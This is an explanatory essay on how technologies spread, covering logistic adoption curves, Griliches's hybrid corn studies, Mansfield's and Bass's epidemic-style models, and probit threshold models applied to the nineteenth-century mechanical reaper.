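# How Fast Technologies Spread: Epidemic, Probit and Evolutionary Models of Diffusion

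## What an adoption curve records

The diffusion of innovations is the spread of a new technology from its first users to the other people and firms that could use it. It is usually slow, and its speed differs a great deal between technologies. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) reports that the clothes washer took more than forty years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video cassette recorder took fewer than ten. A plot of the share of users against time usually has the shape of a stretched S, nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Most diffusion theory is meant to explain the long lower part of the S, since it is not obvious why everybody does not adopt a better technology at once.

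Following the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, writers on diffusion distinguish it from invention (the first demonstration that a thing can work) and innovation (its first commercial use). Grübler's *Time for a Change* illustrates the distinction with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago showed in 1942 that a controlled fission reaction was possible. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial power sixteen years later, and some forty years after that more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 percent of American electricity. A lag of fifteen to forty years between invention and innovation is typical of the major innovations of the past two centuries. An adoption curve omits this lag because it starts with commercial use. Published curves also leave out most inventions, because most never find a market.

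Adoption is the first use of a technology by one firm or person. Diffusion is the growth in the share of potential users who have adopted it, or in the share of output that it produces. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, insists on distinguishing the two because adoption depends on firms' decisions, while the effects on jobs, profits and productivity depend on how much of an industry's output comes from the new method.

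### The logistic curve

The usual formula for the S is the logistic. Let P be the share of potential users who have adopted at time t, and let K be the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The logistic equation is

dP/dt = bP(K − P)/K

Growth at any moment is therefore proportional to the users there already are, P, and to the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, (K − P)/K. Early on that fraction is close to 1 and P grows at a rate of about b a year, like money at compound interest. Later the unfilled fraction shrinks and growth dies away. The steepest point comes exactly halfway, at P = K/2. Solving the equation gives

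P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where a is a constant that slides the whole curve earlier or later on the calendar.

The curve has a convenient property. Take the odds, P/(K − P), which compare the filled part of the ceiling with the unfilled part, and then take their natural logarithm. The rate of change of this "log-odds" is (dP/dt)/P + (dP/dt)/(K − P), or K(dP/dt)/[P(K − P)]. Substitute the logistic equation for dP/dt and everything cancels except b. So

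ln[P/(K − P)] = a + bt

and an S-curve becomes a straight line with slope b. Before computers this mattered a lot, since anyone can fit a straight line. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, the study of American farmers' switch to hybrid seed from which most economic work on diffusion descends, fitted such lines for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He made no great claims for the formula. He called his curves a summary device, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average".

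Three numbers then describe a history of diffusion: the slope b, the ceiling K, and the origin, which is the date the process starts. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so the origin must be set by convention. Griliches used the date when an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling, because by then the seed had passed the experimental stage and farmers could buy it in commercial quantities.

A slope of 0.5 means little to most readers, so it helps to turn it into years. At 10 percent of the ceiling the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1. The log-odds must therefore climb from −ln 9 to +ln 9, a distance of 2 ln 9, which equals ln 81, or about 4.39. They climb at b a year, so

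10–90 time = ln 81 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 8.8 years when b = 0.5 and 29 years when b = 0.15. The American canal network, one of Grübler's cases, took 31 years, so its b was about 0.14. He collected 265 processes of technical and social change in the United States, with 10–90 times ranging from a few years to two or three centuries. The largest group took between fifteen and thirty years. He suspects that his samples include too few brief episodes, such as clothing fashions.

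A technology takes about as long to go from 1 percent to 50 percent of its ceiling as it does to go from 10 percent to 90 percent. With a slope of 0.15, going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes some thirty years, and for much of that time a casual observer could think the technology had failed.

The hazard rate is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so in the next short interval. On a logistic curve, it equals the number of new adopters, bP(K − P)/K, divided by the number of eventual adopters remaining, K − P, which gives bP/K. With b = 0.5, the hazard is 5 percent a year when a tenth of the ceiling is full, 25 percent at the halfway point and 45 percent when nine tenths are full. The flow of new adopters is the same at one tenth as at nine tenths (4.5 percent of the ceiling a year) and peaks in between. The late slowdown therefore comes entirely from a shortage of people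 left to adopt, since those who remain are more likely to adopt in any given year than their predecessors were.

If the hazard stayed constant, the adoption curve would rise fastest on the first day and flatten from then on, rather than forming an S. A theory of the S-curve therefore has to explain why the hazard starts low and rises. The economist Edwin Mansfield built his influential 1961 model on the hazard. As Metcalfe describes it, Mansfield took the number of firms adopting in an interval as a proportion of those that had not yet adopted, and made that proportion depend on how many already had.

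### What to count, and out of how many

The same technology can have several adoption curves, depending on what is counted. Suppose that five firms out of a hundred make 60 percent of an industry's output, and that these five switch completely to a new process while no other firm adopts it. Diffusion is then 5 percent by firms and 60 percent by output. Suppose instead that all hundred firms use the process for a small part of their production. Diffusion is then 100 percent by firms, but may be only 2 or 3 percent by output. Counting workers or machines would give different figures again.

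Most of the data make it difficult to tell how intensively adopters use a technology. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. Card transactions per person, by contrast, include intensity of use. They equal the share of people with a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder, and that average can keep rising long after the share has stopped.

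In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) plotted Iowa's switch to hybrid seed in three ways: the share of farmers who had ever tried it, the share of corn acreage planted with it, and the share of farmers planting nothing else. A farmer joins the first count by planting a trial plot, but joins the last only after giving up the old seed altogether. Almost nobody planted a whole farm with hybrids on the first try, so the date of a farmer's switch depends on which count is used.

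Researchers must choose the denominator, the number of potential users, as carefully as the numerator. A potential user is anyone for whom the technology could be worth having, and nobody knows in advance how many there are. In Hall's figures, electric motors levelled off at around 90 percent of the horsepower in American factories, presumably because other engines suited some specialized jobs better. That ceiling is easy to see once the full history is available. Griliches estimated the ceiling, K, by plotting his data on special graph paper and trying different values until the points fell roughly on a straight line.

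While a technology is still spreading, its ceiling has to be assumed, and the forecast can depend heavily on the assumption. Suppose 10 percent of firms use a technology today and 30 percent use it five years from now. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the log-odds rise by 0.27 a year, the 10–90 time is about 16 years, and the share after another five years will be 62 percent. If the ceiling is 40 percent, the same two observations give a slope of 0.44, a 10–90 time of 10 years, and a share of only 39 percent. The lower ceiling gives a shorter 10–90 time because that time measures progress towards the ceiling, and the same rise in adoption covers more of the distance to a low ceiling. A 10–90 time is therefore nearly useless for forecasting unless the ceiling is also given.

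Ceilings also change. Griliches wrote in 1960 that the ceiling for hybrid corn was "not unique or constant" and would shift with better hybrids, a better market for corn or a large change in acreage. Metcalfe points out that if b or K changes along the way, the path will not be a logistic curve, even if the process follows the logistic equation at each moment. Many real curves are indeed lopsided, with their steepest point well below half the ceiling.

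How well a logistic curve fits depends on what one counts. It usually fits simple shares of adopters well. Comin and Mestieri report that it does much worse on measures that include intensity of use, failing to give a good fit in 53 percent of 3,921 technology-country pairs. The most common problem, found in 1,098 pairs, was a ceiling that kept rising. Cars, personal computers and cash machines were among the technologies affected.

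### Pooling places that started at different times

A country's adoption curve is the sum of its regions' curves, and it can rise much more slowly than any of them. Consider two regions of equal size that each take 4.4 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, with the second ten years behind the first. The combined share reaches 10 percent when the first region is at 20 percent. It then stays near 50 percent for several years until adoption picks up in the second region, and reaches 90 percent only when that region is at 80 percent. The combined share therefore takes almost 13 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 4.4 years in each region.

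Griliches's estimates for Nebraska show a milder version of this in real data. For the state as a whole he estimated a slope of 0.62, a 10–90 time of 7.1 years. All six districts he estimated within the state were faster, with slopes between 0.82 and 0.94 and 10–90 times between 4.7 and 5.4 years. But their origins were spread over nearly five years, from 1937 to 1942, so the state's curve mixes the speed at which farmers accepted the seed with the dates at which suitable seed reached them.

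Griliches knew that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, but he thought the approximation good enough where the parts developed in similar ways. The economic historian Paul David was less comfortable with it. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003), he notes that pooling all the states would give a curve with a much smaller slope than many of the regions had. Anyone who read the slope as an index of how profitable the seed was, as Griliches and Mansfield did, would conclude that hybrid corn was less profitable in the country as a whole than in the regions that took it up early, even though much of the delay came from the seed companies' timetable. David also asks why counties should be fine enough if states are too coarse, a question with no obviously correct answer. Because pooling can flatten a curve, slow national or worldwide adoption is weak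 evidence that individual users were slow.

### Rival explanations of the same curve

*Models of Technology Diffusion* (Geroski, 1999) surveys theories of how an S-shaped adoption curve arises. In epidemic models, which Geroski found to be the most common kind, people adopt late because they lack information about the technology, which they get from existing users. In probit, or threshold, models, potential users differ in size, costs or aims, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. Geroski also covers models of density dependence, borrowed from population ecology, in which a growing number of users first makes a technology respectable and then increases competition. In models of information cascades, early users hesitate between variants until one takes the lead, and later users then copy that choice. Evolutionary models resemble the ecological ones in that they follow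 a whole population of rivals. In these models, a technique spreads because the firms using it grow faster than the others, and because other firms search for it or copy it.

David derives the same logistic curve from epidemic, probit and evolutionary models, but the slope b means something different in each. In his epidemic version, b is the chance that a non-user who has just learned of the technology goes on to adopt it. In the evolutionary version, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the growth of firms with the new technique and the growth of firms without it. In the probit, or threshold, version, b is the rate at which the threshold for adoption falls, multiplied by a measure of how tightly potential users cluster. In that version, a slope of 0.5 could come from a threshold that falls 10 percent a year among closely matched firms or 25 percent a year among more varied ones, and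 in neither case would it measure how profitable the technology is.

A good logistic fit therefore cannot identify the mechanism behind adoption; that takes other kinds of evidence. The mechanism matters to anyone trying to speed up adoption. A publicity campaign or a demonstration farm should help if adoption is limited by the spread of information, as in epidemic models, but it will do very little for firms that already know all about the machine and are waiting for its price to fall.

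## Hybrid corn and the epidemic model

In 1941 two rural sociologists, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, interviewed 259 farmers in two neighbouring Iowa communities about hybrid corn, a new kind of seed. All but two had adopted it, some as early as 1928. Ryan and Gross asked when each farmer had first heard of the seed, from whom, and when he had first planted it. Their 1943 article, *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities*, reports that farmers most often first heard of the seed from salesmen but most often credited their neighbours with persuading them. Most had known about the seed for years before planting any.

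Breeders produce hybrid corn seed by fertilizing corn with its own pollen for several generations, which gives uniform but weak plants, and then crossing two unrelated lines to restore the vigour. At first the seed was too expensive to sell because the weak parent plants bore so little of it. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut experiment station, solved this problem by crossing two of these hybrids. Farmers had to buy new seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yielded much less. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of "a method of inventing", because breeders had to repeat the work for each climate. A hybrid bred for Iowa, for example, was of little use in Alabama.

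### Profit as the explanation

Ryan and Gross had studied individual farmers, but Griliches compared places. He fitted a straight line to each place's log-odds, dropping observations below 5 percent or above 95 percent of the ceiling, where a small error in the share has a large effect on the log-odds. A few of his state estimates show how much the states differed. The 10–90 times here are calculated from his slopes.

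| State | Origin (10% of ceiling) | Slope | 10–90 time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 6.4 years | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 years | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 years | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 years | 80% |

The lines fitted very well, with an R² (the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.99 for every state. Griliches advised caution about these figures because they describe the transformed data with the extremes removed. Some of the S-shape may also have come from the way the Department of Agriculture estimated the acreage shares. It used postal questionnaires that about seven in ten recipients did not answer, and its instructions to state statisticians amounted to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust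 the data." Griliches read the statisticians' correspondence and concluded that they had based their estimates mostly on the replies.

He attributed the origins to the seed companies. Companies first entered areas where they expected to sell the most seed at the least cost, which he measured by market density, the share of farmland that would eventually grow hybrid corn. Selling costs varied widely. In the Corn Belt, salesmen calling on each farmer sold almost 90 percent of the seed, while in the South, where corn plots were small and scattered, farmers had to get it from a store.

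In his first regressions, he could hardly distinguish the effect of companies seeking profit from that of seed simply spreading outwards, because density fell steadily with distance from Iowa. He then pooled the districts that had started in the same year, which gave sixteen groups, and regressed their origins on density and on the earliest origin in the neighbourhood. The coefficient on density was −17.8, with a standard error of 2.5, and R² was 0.98. An area with ten percentage points more of its farmland in corn thus got its seed about 1.8 years sooner, given its neighbours' dates. This result overstates the support for the theory, because grouping districts by the date to be explained averages out the exceptions. When he grouped them by growing season instead, the coefficient fell to −10.5, with a standard error of 5.6.

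Griliches's historical evidence that seed companies entered larger markets first is stronger than his regression. The inventors of hybrid corn worked in New York and Connecticut, yet commercial production began in the middle of the Corn Belt. Southeastern Pennsylvania grew more corn than the districts around it and got hybrids before they did. Company executives also told Griliches that they chose territories by the size of the market. Public research mattered too. The Minnesota and Wisconsin experiment stations began their work early, and hybrids spread north faster than south.

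He attributed the slopes, by contrast, to farmers, because seed was seldom scarce after the first few years. He hypothesized that farmers switch faster when they gain more. To make places comparable, he multiplied each slope by its ceiling, then regressed the result on the average corn acreage per farm and the extra yield from hybrids. Across the 132 districts, each additional bushel per acre raised the adjusted slope by 0.079 and each additional acre of corn per farm raised it by 0.0073, with an R² of 0.57. In a district with a slope of 0.5 and a ceiling near 100 percent, three more bushels per acre would have cut the time adoption took to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling from almost nine years to six.

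Farmers' yields before hybrids arrived predicted the slope about as well. Hybrids were expected to yield about 20 percent more everywhere, so a farmer would gain twelve bushels an acre on land that yielded sixty but only four on land that yielded twenty.

The same variables accounted for 71 percent of the variation in transformed ceilings between states. Some farmers had no reason to switch. A man who grew corn on his worst land to feed a cow and a few chickens had no use for a bigger crop, so the new seed would pay him only if he could use the freed land for something else.

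### Profit or neighbours

Some rural sociologists thought this left out too much. In 1959 Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus used the spread of hybrid sorghum in Kansas to compare profitability with "congruence", the fit between a new practice and what a farmer already knows. Farmers familiar with hybrid corn took up hybrid sorghum readily, even where sorghum was not the main crop. Griliches replied in *Rural Sociology* the next year that the choice between congruence and profitability was "a false dichotomy". A farmer who has seen one hybrid pay off will recognize sooner that another will too, so familiarity affects how quickly he responds to profit.

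In his dissertation Griliches had been blunter, writing that with a little ingenuity he could "redefine 90 per cent of the 'sociological' variables as economic variables". He allowed that personality, schooling and social position might decide which farmer in a district adopted first, but he expected such differences to cancel out between districts. Poor people in the United States also tended to live where corn land was poor, so it was hard to tell whether poverty or the land had slowed adoption. The western edge of the Corn Belt was one of the few exceptions. Griliches argued that farmers there were not especially poor but adopted slowly because yields were low and unreliable.

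Griliches's evidence against the sociologists was weaker than his confidence suggested. The social variable he tried, an index of the level of living, was insignificant, but it measures comfort rather than who talks to whom. Ryan and Gross had studied two neighbouring communities where the seed was worth about the same to everyone, so their interviews could not have shown much effect of profit, and both sides could easily be right.

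Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, used later data, better estimating techniques and alternative measures of the speed of diffusion to reassess how much of the variation between states profitability explains. The later data mattered because some of the original ceilings had been too low. In 1960 Griliches still expected the South to level off at 70 to 80 percent, but according to Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, hybrids already covered 96.3 percent of the nation's corn acreage that year. A ceiling set too low makes the slope too steep, so errors in the ceilings distort the speeds that profit was supposed to explain. In his reply to Dixon, Griliches argued for letting the ceiling vary with economic conditions.

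### Was the early seed worth buying?

Sutch makes the more basic objection that hybrid seed may not have been profitable at all when the first farmers bought it. The 15 to 20 percent yield advantage that Griliches relied on came from sources published between 1940 and 1952. For the earlier years Sutch used the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, in which volunteer farmers grew several varieties side by side. From 1926 to 1933 the hybrids yielded 9.3 percent more on average, and only 7 percent more in the district that adopted first.

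The average Iowa farmer harvested about 38 bushels an acre in those years, so he could expect fewer than four extra bushels. Farmers in the tests, who got 61, might gain six. Hybrid seed cost $6 a bushel, enough for two acres, or $3 an acre. With corn at 32 cents, its price in 1931 and 1932, a farmer needed more than nine extra bushels to get his money back.

Griliches knew about the experiment-station trials but rejected them because their yields were far above ordinary farmers' yields, by margins that varied from state to state. Sutch answers that his argument depends only on the percentage advantage, and that unusually good farming would exaggerate the gain in bushels. Sutch's calculation is weaker on the price of corn. At the late-1920s price of 80 cents a bushel, four bushels would have covered the cost of the seed. Prices also recovered from their 1932 low as drought cut the harvests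 of the mid-1930s.

To explain why some farmers bought early, Sutch points to Henry A. Wallace, who founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it after becoming Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. The company's salesmen gave a doubtful farmer enough free seed for half his land, in return for half of the extra crop. They typically made the offer to one farmer on each lane, so that the neighbours could watch. In 1936 the Agriculture Department's widely distributed yearbook advertised yield gains of "up to 35 percent".

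That summer brought a severe drought, and in many parts of Iowa the hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in 1937. Breeders then kept improving the seed, and according to Sutch this made the switch to hybrids permanent.

Sutch's case is strongest for the years before 1936. Hybrids covered only 6 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935, and Griliches had discarded observations below 5 percent of the ceiling, so most of his Iowa curve covers years when the seed was clearly better. Griliches's estimate that Kansas farmers earned 300 to 1,000 percent on the extra cost of seed also uses data from the 1940s and early 1950s. Sutch's evidence therefore weakens Griliches's findings less than it weakens the idea that the seed was superior from the start and farmers needed only time to notice.

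### From conversations to an S-curve

Griliches did not derive the logistic curve from farmers' behaviour. He suggested only that farmers would notice a larger gain sooner. The epidemic model provides a mechanism by treating adoption like an infection that users pass to non-users.

Take a large group of farmers who would all gain equally from a new seed, and let P be the share already using it. Each farmer has c conversations a year with others chosen at random. A non-user's partner is a user with probability P, so he has cP conversations a year with users. Suppose each of these persuades him with probability β. His hazard rate is then cβP. Non-users make up a share 1 − P of the group, so the share of users grows by

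dP/dt = cβP(1 − P)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100 percent and a slope b equal to cβ. With ten conversations a year and a 5 percent chance of persuasion in each conversation with a user, b is 0.5 and the 10–90 time is 8.8 years. When 1 percent are users, 99 conversations in 100 are with non-users, so the share grows by only half a percentage point a year. At 50 percent it grows by 12.5 points a year. Growth slows again near the end because users mostly meet other users.

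The derivation makes the strong assumptions that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that every conversation is equally persuasive, and that nobody gives up the seed. David complains that the word-of-mouth mechanism also ignores that farmers can decide to look for information. A farmer who stood to gain a lot could write to the experiment station instead of waiting to meet a user.

### Mansfield's twelve innovations

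Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, applied this kind of model to large firms instead of farms. He collected data on how quickly major firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads adopted twelve important innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. Metcalfe reports that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation, though the time varied widely.

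Mansfield made the hazard depend on an innovation's profitability and the size of the investment it requires, as well as on P, the share of firms already using it. He approximated this relation by its simplest terms and required the number of users to shrink towards zero as one goes back in time, which removes any adoption that does not depend on existing users. The hazard is then φP, where φ varies with profitability and investment size, and the result is again a logistic curve with slope φ.

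He estimated a slope for each innovation and then tried to explain why the slopes differed. He measured profitability by comparing the payback period firms required of their investments with the one the innovation offered, and he measured the size of the investment relative to the firms' total assets. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that required larger investments spread more slowly. Metcalfe reports that profitability and investment size together typically accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in slopes. The durability of the equipment, the growth of the firms and the phase of the business cycle added nothing useful to the explanation.

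The fit is impressive but rests on little data. Mansfield estimated six coefficients from twelve innovations, because he gave each industry its own constant in addition to the two explanatory variables. He also used a single profitability figure for each innovation, although, as Metcalfe points out, prices and performance usually change as a technology spreads. The test is weak evidence of how information travelled, because the regression could look much the same if firms adopted profitable machines sooner for some reason unrelated to imitation.

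### The Bass model

The pure epidemic model cannot start by itself. With no users there is nobody to pass on the news, and P stays at zero for ever. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass allowed for adoption without contact, the part that Mansfield's condition had removed. His equation is

dP/dt = (p + qP)(1 − P)

The hazard is now p + qP, where p is the chance per year that a non-user adopts regardless of how many others have, perhaps because of an advertisement or a salesman. The influence of existing users, measured by q, adds qP to the hazard. If q is zero, the hazard is constant and the curve has no S-shape. The equation reduces to the epidemic model when p is zero.

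Starting from no users, the solution is

P = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p)e^−(p+q)t)

The table shows it for p = 0.02 and q = 0.4. The middle columns split the current growth rate, in percentage points per year, between the two parts of the hazard.

| Year | Users | Growth from p | Growth from q | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4% |
| 4 | 17% | 1.7 | 5.7 | 9% |
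| 6 | 35% | 1.3 | 9.1 | 16% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.9 | 9.8 | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 0.5 | 7.3 | 32% |
| 12 | 88% | 0.2 | 4.2 | 37% |

Growth peaks just after year seven, when 47.5 percent use the product. Within two years, existing users account for more of the growth than outside influence (p) does, and p ultimately brings in only about 15 percent of all adopters. Those few adopters still determine when the product takes off. Halving p delays the 10 percent mark by 1.3 years but lengthens the time from 10 to 90 percent adoption only from 9.6 years to 10.2, whereas halving q, the influence of existing users, lengthens it to 17.3.

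A positive q means only that the hazard rises with the share of users. The hazard would also rise if the product became cheaper each year, so p and q need not represent the influence of salesmen and neighbours, as they might in Iowa. Wallace's offer to one farmer on each lane combined the two influences, since the salesman persuaded the first farmer and that farmer's field was meant to persuade the rest.

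### Is information really the brake?

The epidemic model does not explain slow industrial diffusion well, because firms would hear about a new machine long before they bought it. If each firm talks once a month to another firm chosen at random from its industry, and a tenth of the firms use the machine, 92 percent of the others will have spoken to a user within two years. Yet a 10–90 time of 29 years, or a slope of 0.15, would require each conversation with a user to persuade a non-user only 1.25 percent of the time, so a firm would need an average of eighty such conversations before buying.

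Large firms also have engineers, trade journals and suppliers eager to sell to them. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in which rivals had imitated 60 percent of the patented successful ones within four years of introduction. Copying a product usually takes far more technical knowledge than buying a machine. If competitors can learn that much in four years, it is hard to see why potential customers should need decades to learn that a machine exists.

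The Iowa interviews show the same gap between hearing and acting. A defender of the model can reply that convincing evidence, or the skill to use the technology well, spreads slowly. Griliches suggested something similar when he compared farmers to statisticians who keep sampling until they are sure that two averages differ. In the standard calculation, halving the difference requires about four times as many observations. With one harvest a year and yields that vary with the weather, farmers could take a long time to confirm a small advantage. The small first plantings in Iowa fit this explanation, and Griliches noted that newcomers became bolder only very late in the process.

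This reply makes more sense for a small farmer than for a steel company, which can run its own trials or pay someone who has. It also weakens the comparison with infection. Farmers all over Iowa saw the same evidence during the drought in the summer of 1936, so it did not have to pass from one farmer to the next. The economist H. Peyton Young later reanalysed the corn data to ask what kind of influence farmers had on one another.

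The assumption that everyone gains equally may be harder to defend. If it were true, every non-user would be someone who had not yet been persuaded. David criticizes Griliches for neglecting the fixed costs of adoption, which a large farm can spread over more acres than a small one. He criticizes Mansfield more sharply on the same point, and proposes instead a probit model in which buyers are fully informed.

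Griliches had already allowed, in his account of ceilings, that some farmers could lose by switching to hybrid corn. Sutch's figures show that two fully informed Iowa farmers could have needed very different corn prices to break even. With a 9.3 percent yield advantage and seed at $3 an acre, a farmer who harvested 61 bushels an acre would break even once corn reached about 53 cents a bushel, while a neighbour who harvested 38 would need about 85 cents.

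## Probit models: adopters who differ

In a probit model, a machine may become profitable on a large farm decades before it does on a small one, even though both farmers judge its value correctly. At any date, the people who would gain from the technology already have it, and the others are right to do without it. Adoption grows only when circumstances change, such as when the machine gets cheaper, so David calls the path a "moving equilibrium".

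Let x be the characteristic that decides how much the technology is worth to a potential user, such as the size of a farm. Adoption pays for everyone whose x is at least x*(t), the threshold at time t. If G(x) is the share of potential users who fall below x, the share of users is

P(t) = 1 − G(x*(t))

This share can rise because the threshold falls or because the potential users change. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, note that economists used such models for household goods like televisions long before they applied them to industrial processes. In the household models, x is income, and a household buys once its income passes a critical level. Probit models are named after the probit, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution, or bell curve.

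### A threshold moving through a bell curve

Suppose grain acreage per farm in a region is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 acres and a standard deviation of 20. A new machine is at first profitable only on farms with at least 150 acres of grain, and this threshold falls by 10 acres a year.

| Year | Threshold (acres) | Farms using the machine | New users in the past year (percentage points) |
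|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.6% | – |
| 1 | 140 | 2.3% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 130 | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 120 | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| 4 | 110 | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| 6 | 90 | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 7 | 80 | 84.1% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 70 | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 9 | 60 | 97.7% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 99.4% | 1.7 |

The threshold falls at the same pace throughout, so the S-shape comes entirely from the bell curve. Few farms are very large, so the first reductions in the threshold bring in hardly any farms, while the same reduction in year five brings in almost a fifth of them all. The hazard rate also rises, although no farmer in the example influences any other. A farm that has not yet adopted has a 4.5 percent chance of adopting in the second year and a 58 percent chance in the eighth.

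On a normal distribution, the points that cut off the top 10 percent and the top 90 percent lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. The 10–90 time is therefore 2.56 times the standard deviation of farm size, divided by the yearly fall in the threshold, or 5.1 years here. If farm sizes varied twice as much, the 10–90 time would be just over ten years. The model can also explain why adoption stops short of 100 percent. If the threshold stopped falling at 80 acres, adoption would level off at 84 percent because the remaining farmers would have no reason to adopt.

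A normal distribution gives an S-curve that is close to a logistic but not identical to it. David obtains an exact logistic by assuming that x follows a log-logistic distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale. If m is the median and γ measures how tightly users cluster around it, the odds that a user lies above the threshold are (m/x*)^γ. Let the threshold start at x₀ and fall at a constant proportional rate λ, so that x* = x₀e^−λt. Taking logarithms of the odds then gives

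ln[P/(1 − P)] = γ ln(m/x₀) + γλt

This is the straight line that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with a slope b equal to γλ.

### What a machine has to save

The threshold itself follows from a simple comparison of costs. Take a machine that costs c dollars a year however much the farmer uses it. Harvesting an acre by the old method takes a₁ days of labour and harvesting it with the machine takes a₂. At a daily wage of w, a farmer with x acres saves w(a₁ − a₂)x a year in wages. The machine pays if this saving is at least c, so the threshold is

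x* = c / [w(a₁ − a₂)]

The yearly cost depends on how long the machine lasts and on the interest rate. *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (Pomfret, 1974) uses David's formula, c = (d + r/2)C, where C is the purchase price, d the fraction of the price lost to wear each year and r the interest rate. The formula halves the interest rate because, over the machine's life, the farmer has on average about half the purchase price tied up in it.

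Suppose a $120 machine lasts ten years and the interest rate is 10 percent, so that it costs $18 a year. If the wage is $1.50 a day and the machine saves 0.3 days of labour per acre, each acre saves 45 cents and the threshold is 40 acres. The threshold would fall to 30 acres if the wage rose to $2, if an improved machine saved 0.4 days an acre, or if the machine's price fell to $90. The calculation covers only the current year, and a farmer who expects a cheaper machine soon may do better to wait even if his farm is above the threshold.

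### David's study of the reaper

David built his threshold model to explain why American farmers were slow to adopt the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Farmers had previously cut grain by hand with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the stalks. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, reports that McCormick sold two machines in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 he and his brothers sold more than 5,000.

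In his 1966 article, David argued that most farms had been too small for a reaper, and that the threshold fell in the 1850s because railway building and other construction in the Midwest raised wages relative to the price of the machine. Farms were also growing, but he gave this less weight. Earlier historians had credited the surge to high wheat prices during the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain. The price of wheat is not in the threshold formula, because a reaper saves the same wages whatever the grain sells for, so it can matter only indirectly, by persuading farmers to plant more.

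*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an undated paper on McCormick's sales in the East, summarizes his figures. At the beginning of the 1850s, a farmer needed about 46 acres of grain to justify a reaper, 21 more than the average farm had. Over the next four years, the gap shrank to 5 acres. If the average had stayed at 25 acres, the threshold would have fallen to 30, a fall that with an unchanged machine would have required wages to rise by about half relative to the machine's cost. The average farm was growing, so the actual rise must have been smaller.

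A comparison of averages cannot show how many farms were above the threshold, because that also depends on how much farm sizes varied. With a standard deviation of 15 acres, narrowing the gap between the average farm and the threshold from 21 acres to 5 would have raised the share of farms large enough for a reaper from 8 percent to 37 percent, a surge much like the one David wanted to explain. With a standard deviation of 5 acres, the share would have risen from almost zero to 16 percent.

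Pomfret took up this problem for Ontario, where reapers became common in the 1860s, about a decade later than in the United States. He combined the threshold with the whole distribution of grain acreage, and his predicted numbers of reapers followed the actual ones. He then calculated how many reapers farmers would have had if each cause in turn had not changed. By this measure, better design mattered most, followed by the growth in grain acreage, then wages and machine prices. Pomfret attributes his disagreement with David to David's reliance on the average farm. However, the Ontario boom also came later, when farmers could buy self-raking reapers that needed one operator instead of two, so design may have had more influence there.

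He also found that the effect of each cause depended on the others. A change in wages that had almost no effect while the threshold was far in the tail of the distribution could have a large effect once the threshold reached the range where most farms were. Any ranking of causes therefore applies only to a particular place and period.

### Farmers who shared

The threshold model assumes that each farmer must buy a whole reaper and use it only on his own land. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, objected that farmers could share a machine or hire one. According to Pomfret, a reaper could cut around 110 acres a season, enough for four farms of 25 acres. Two such farms together would have exceeded David's threshold.

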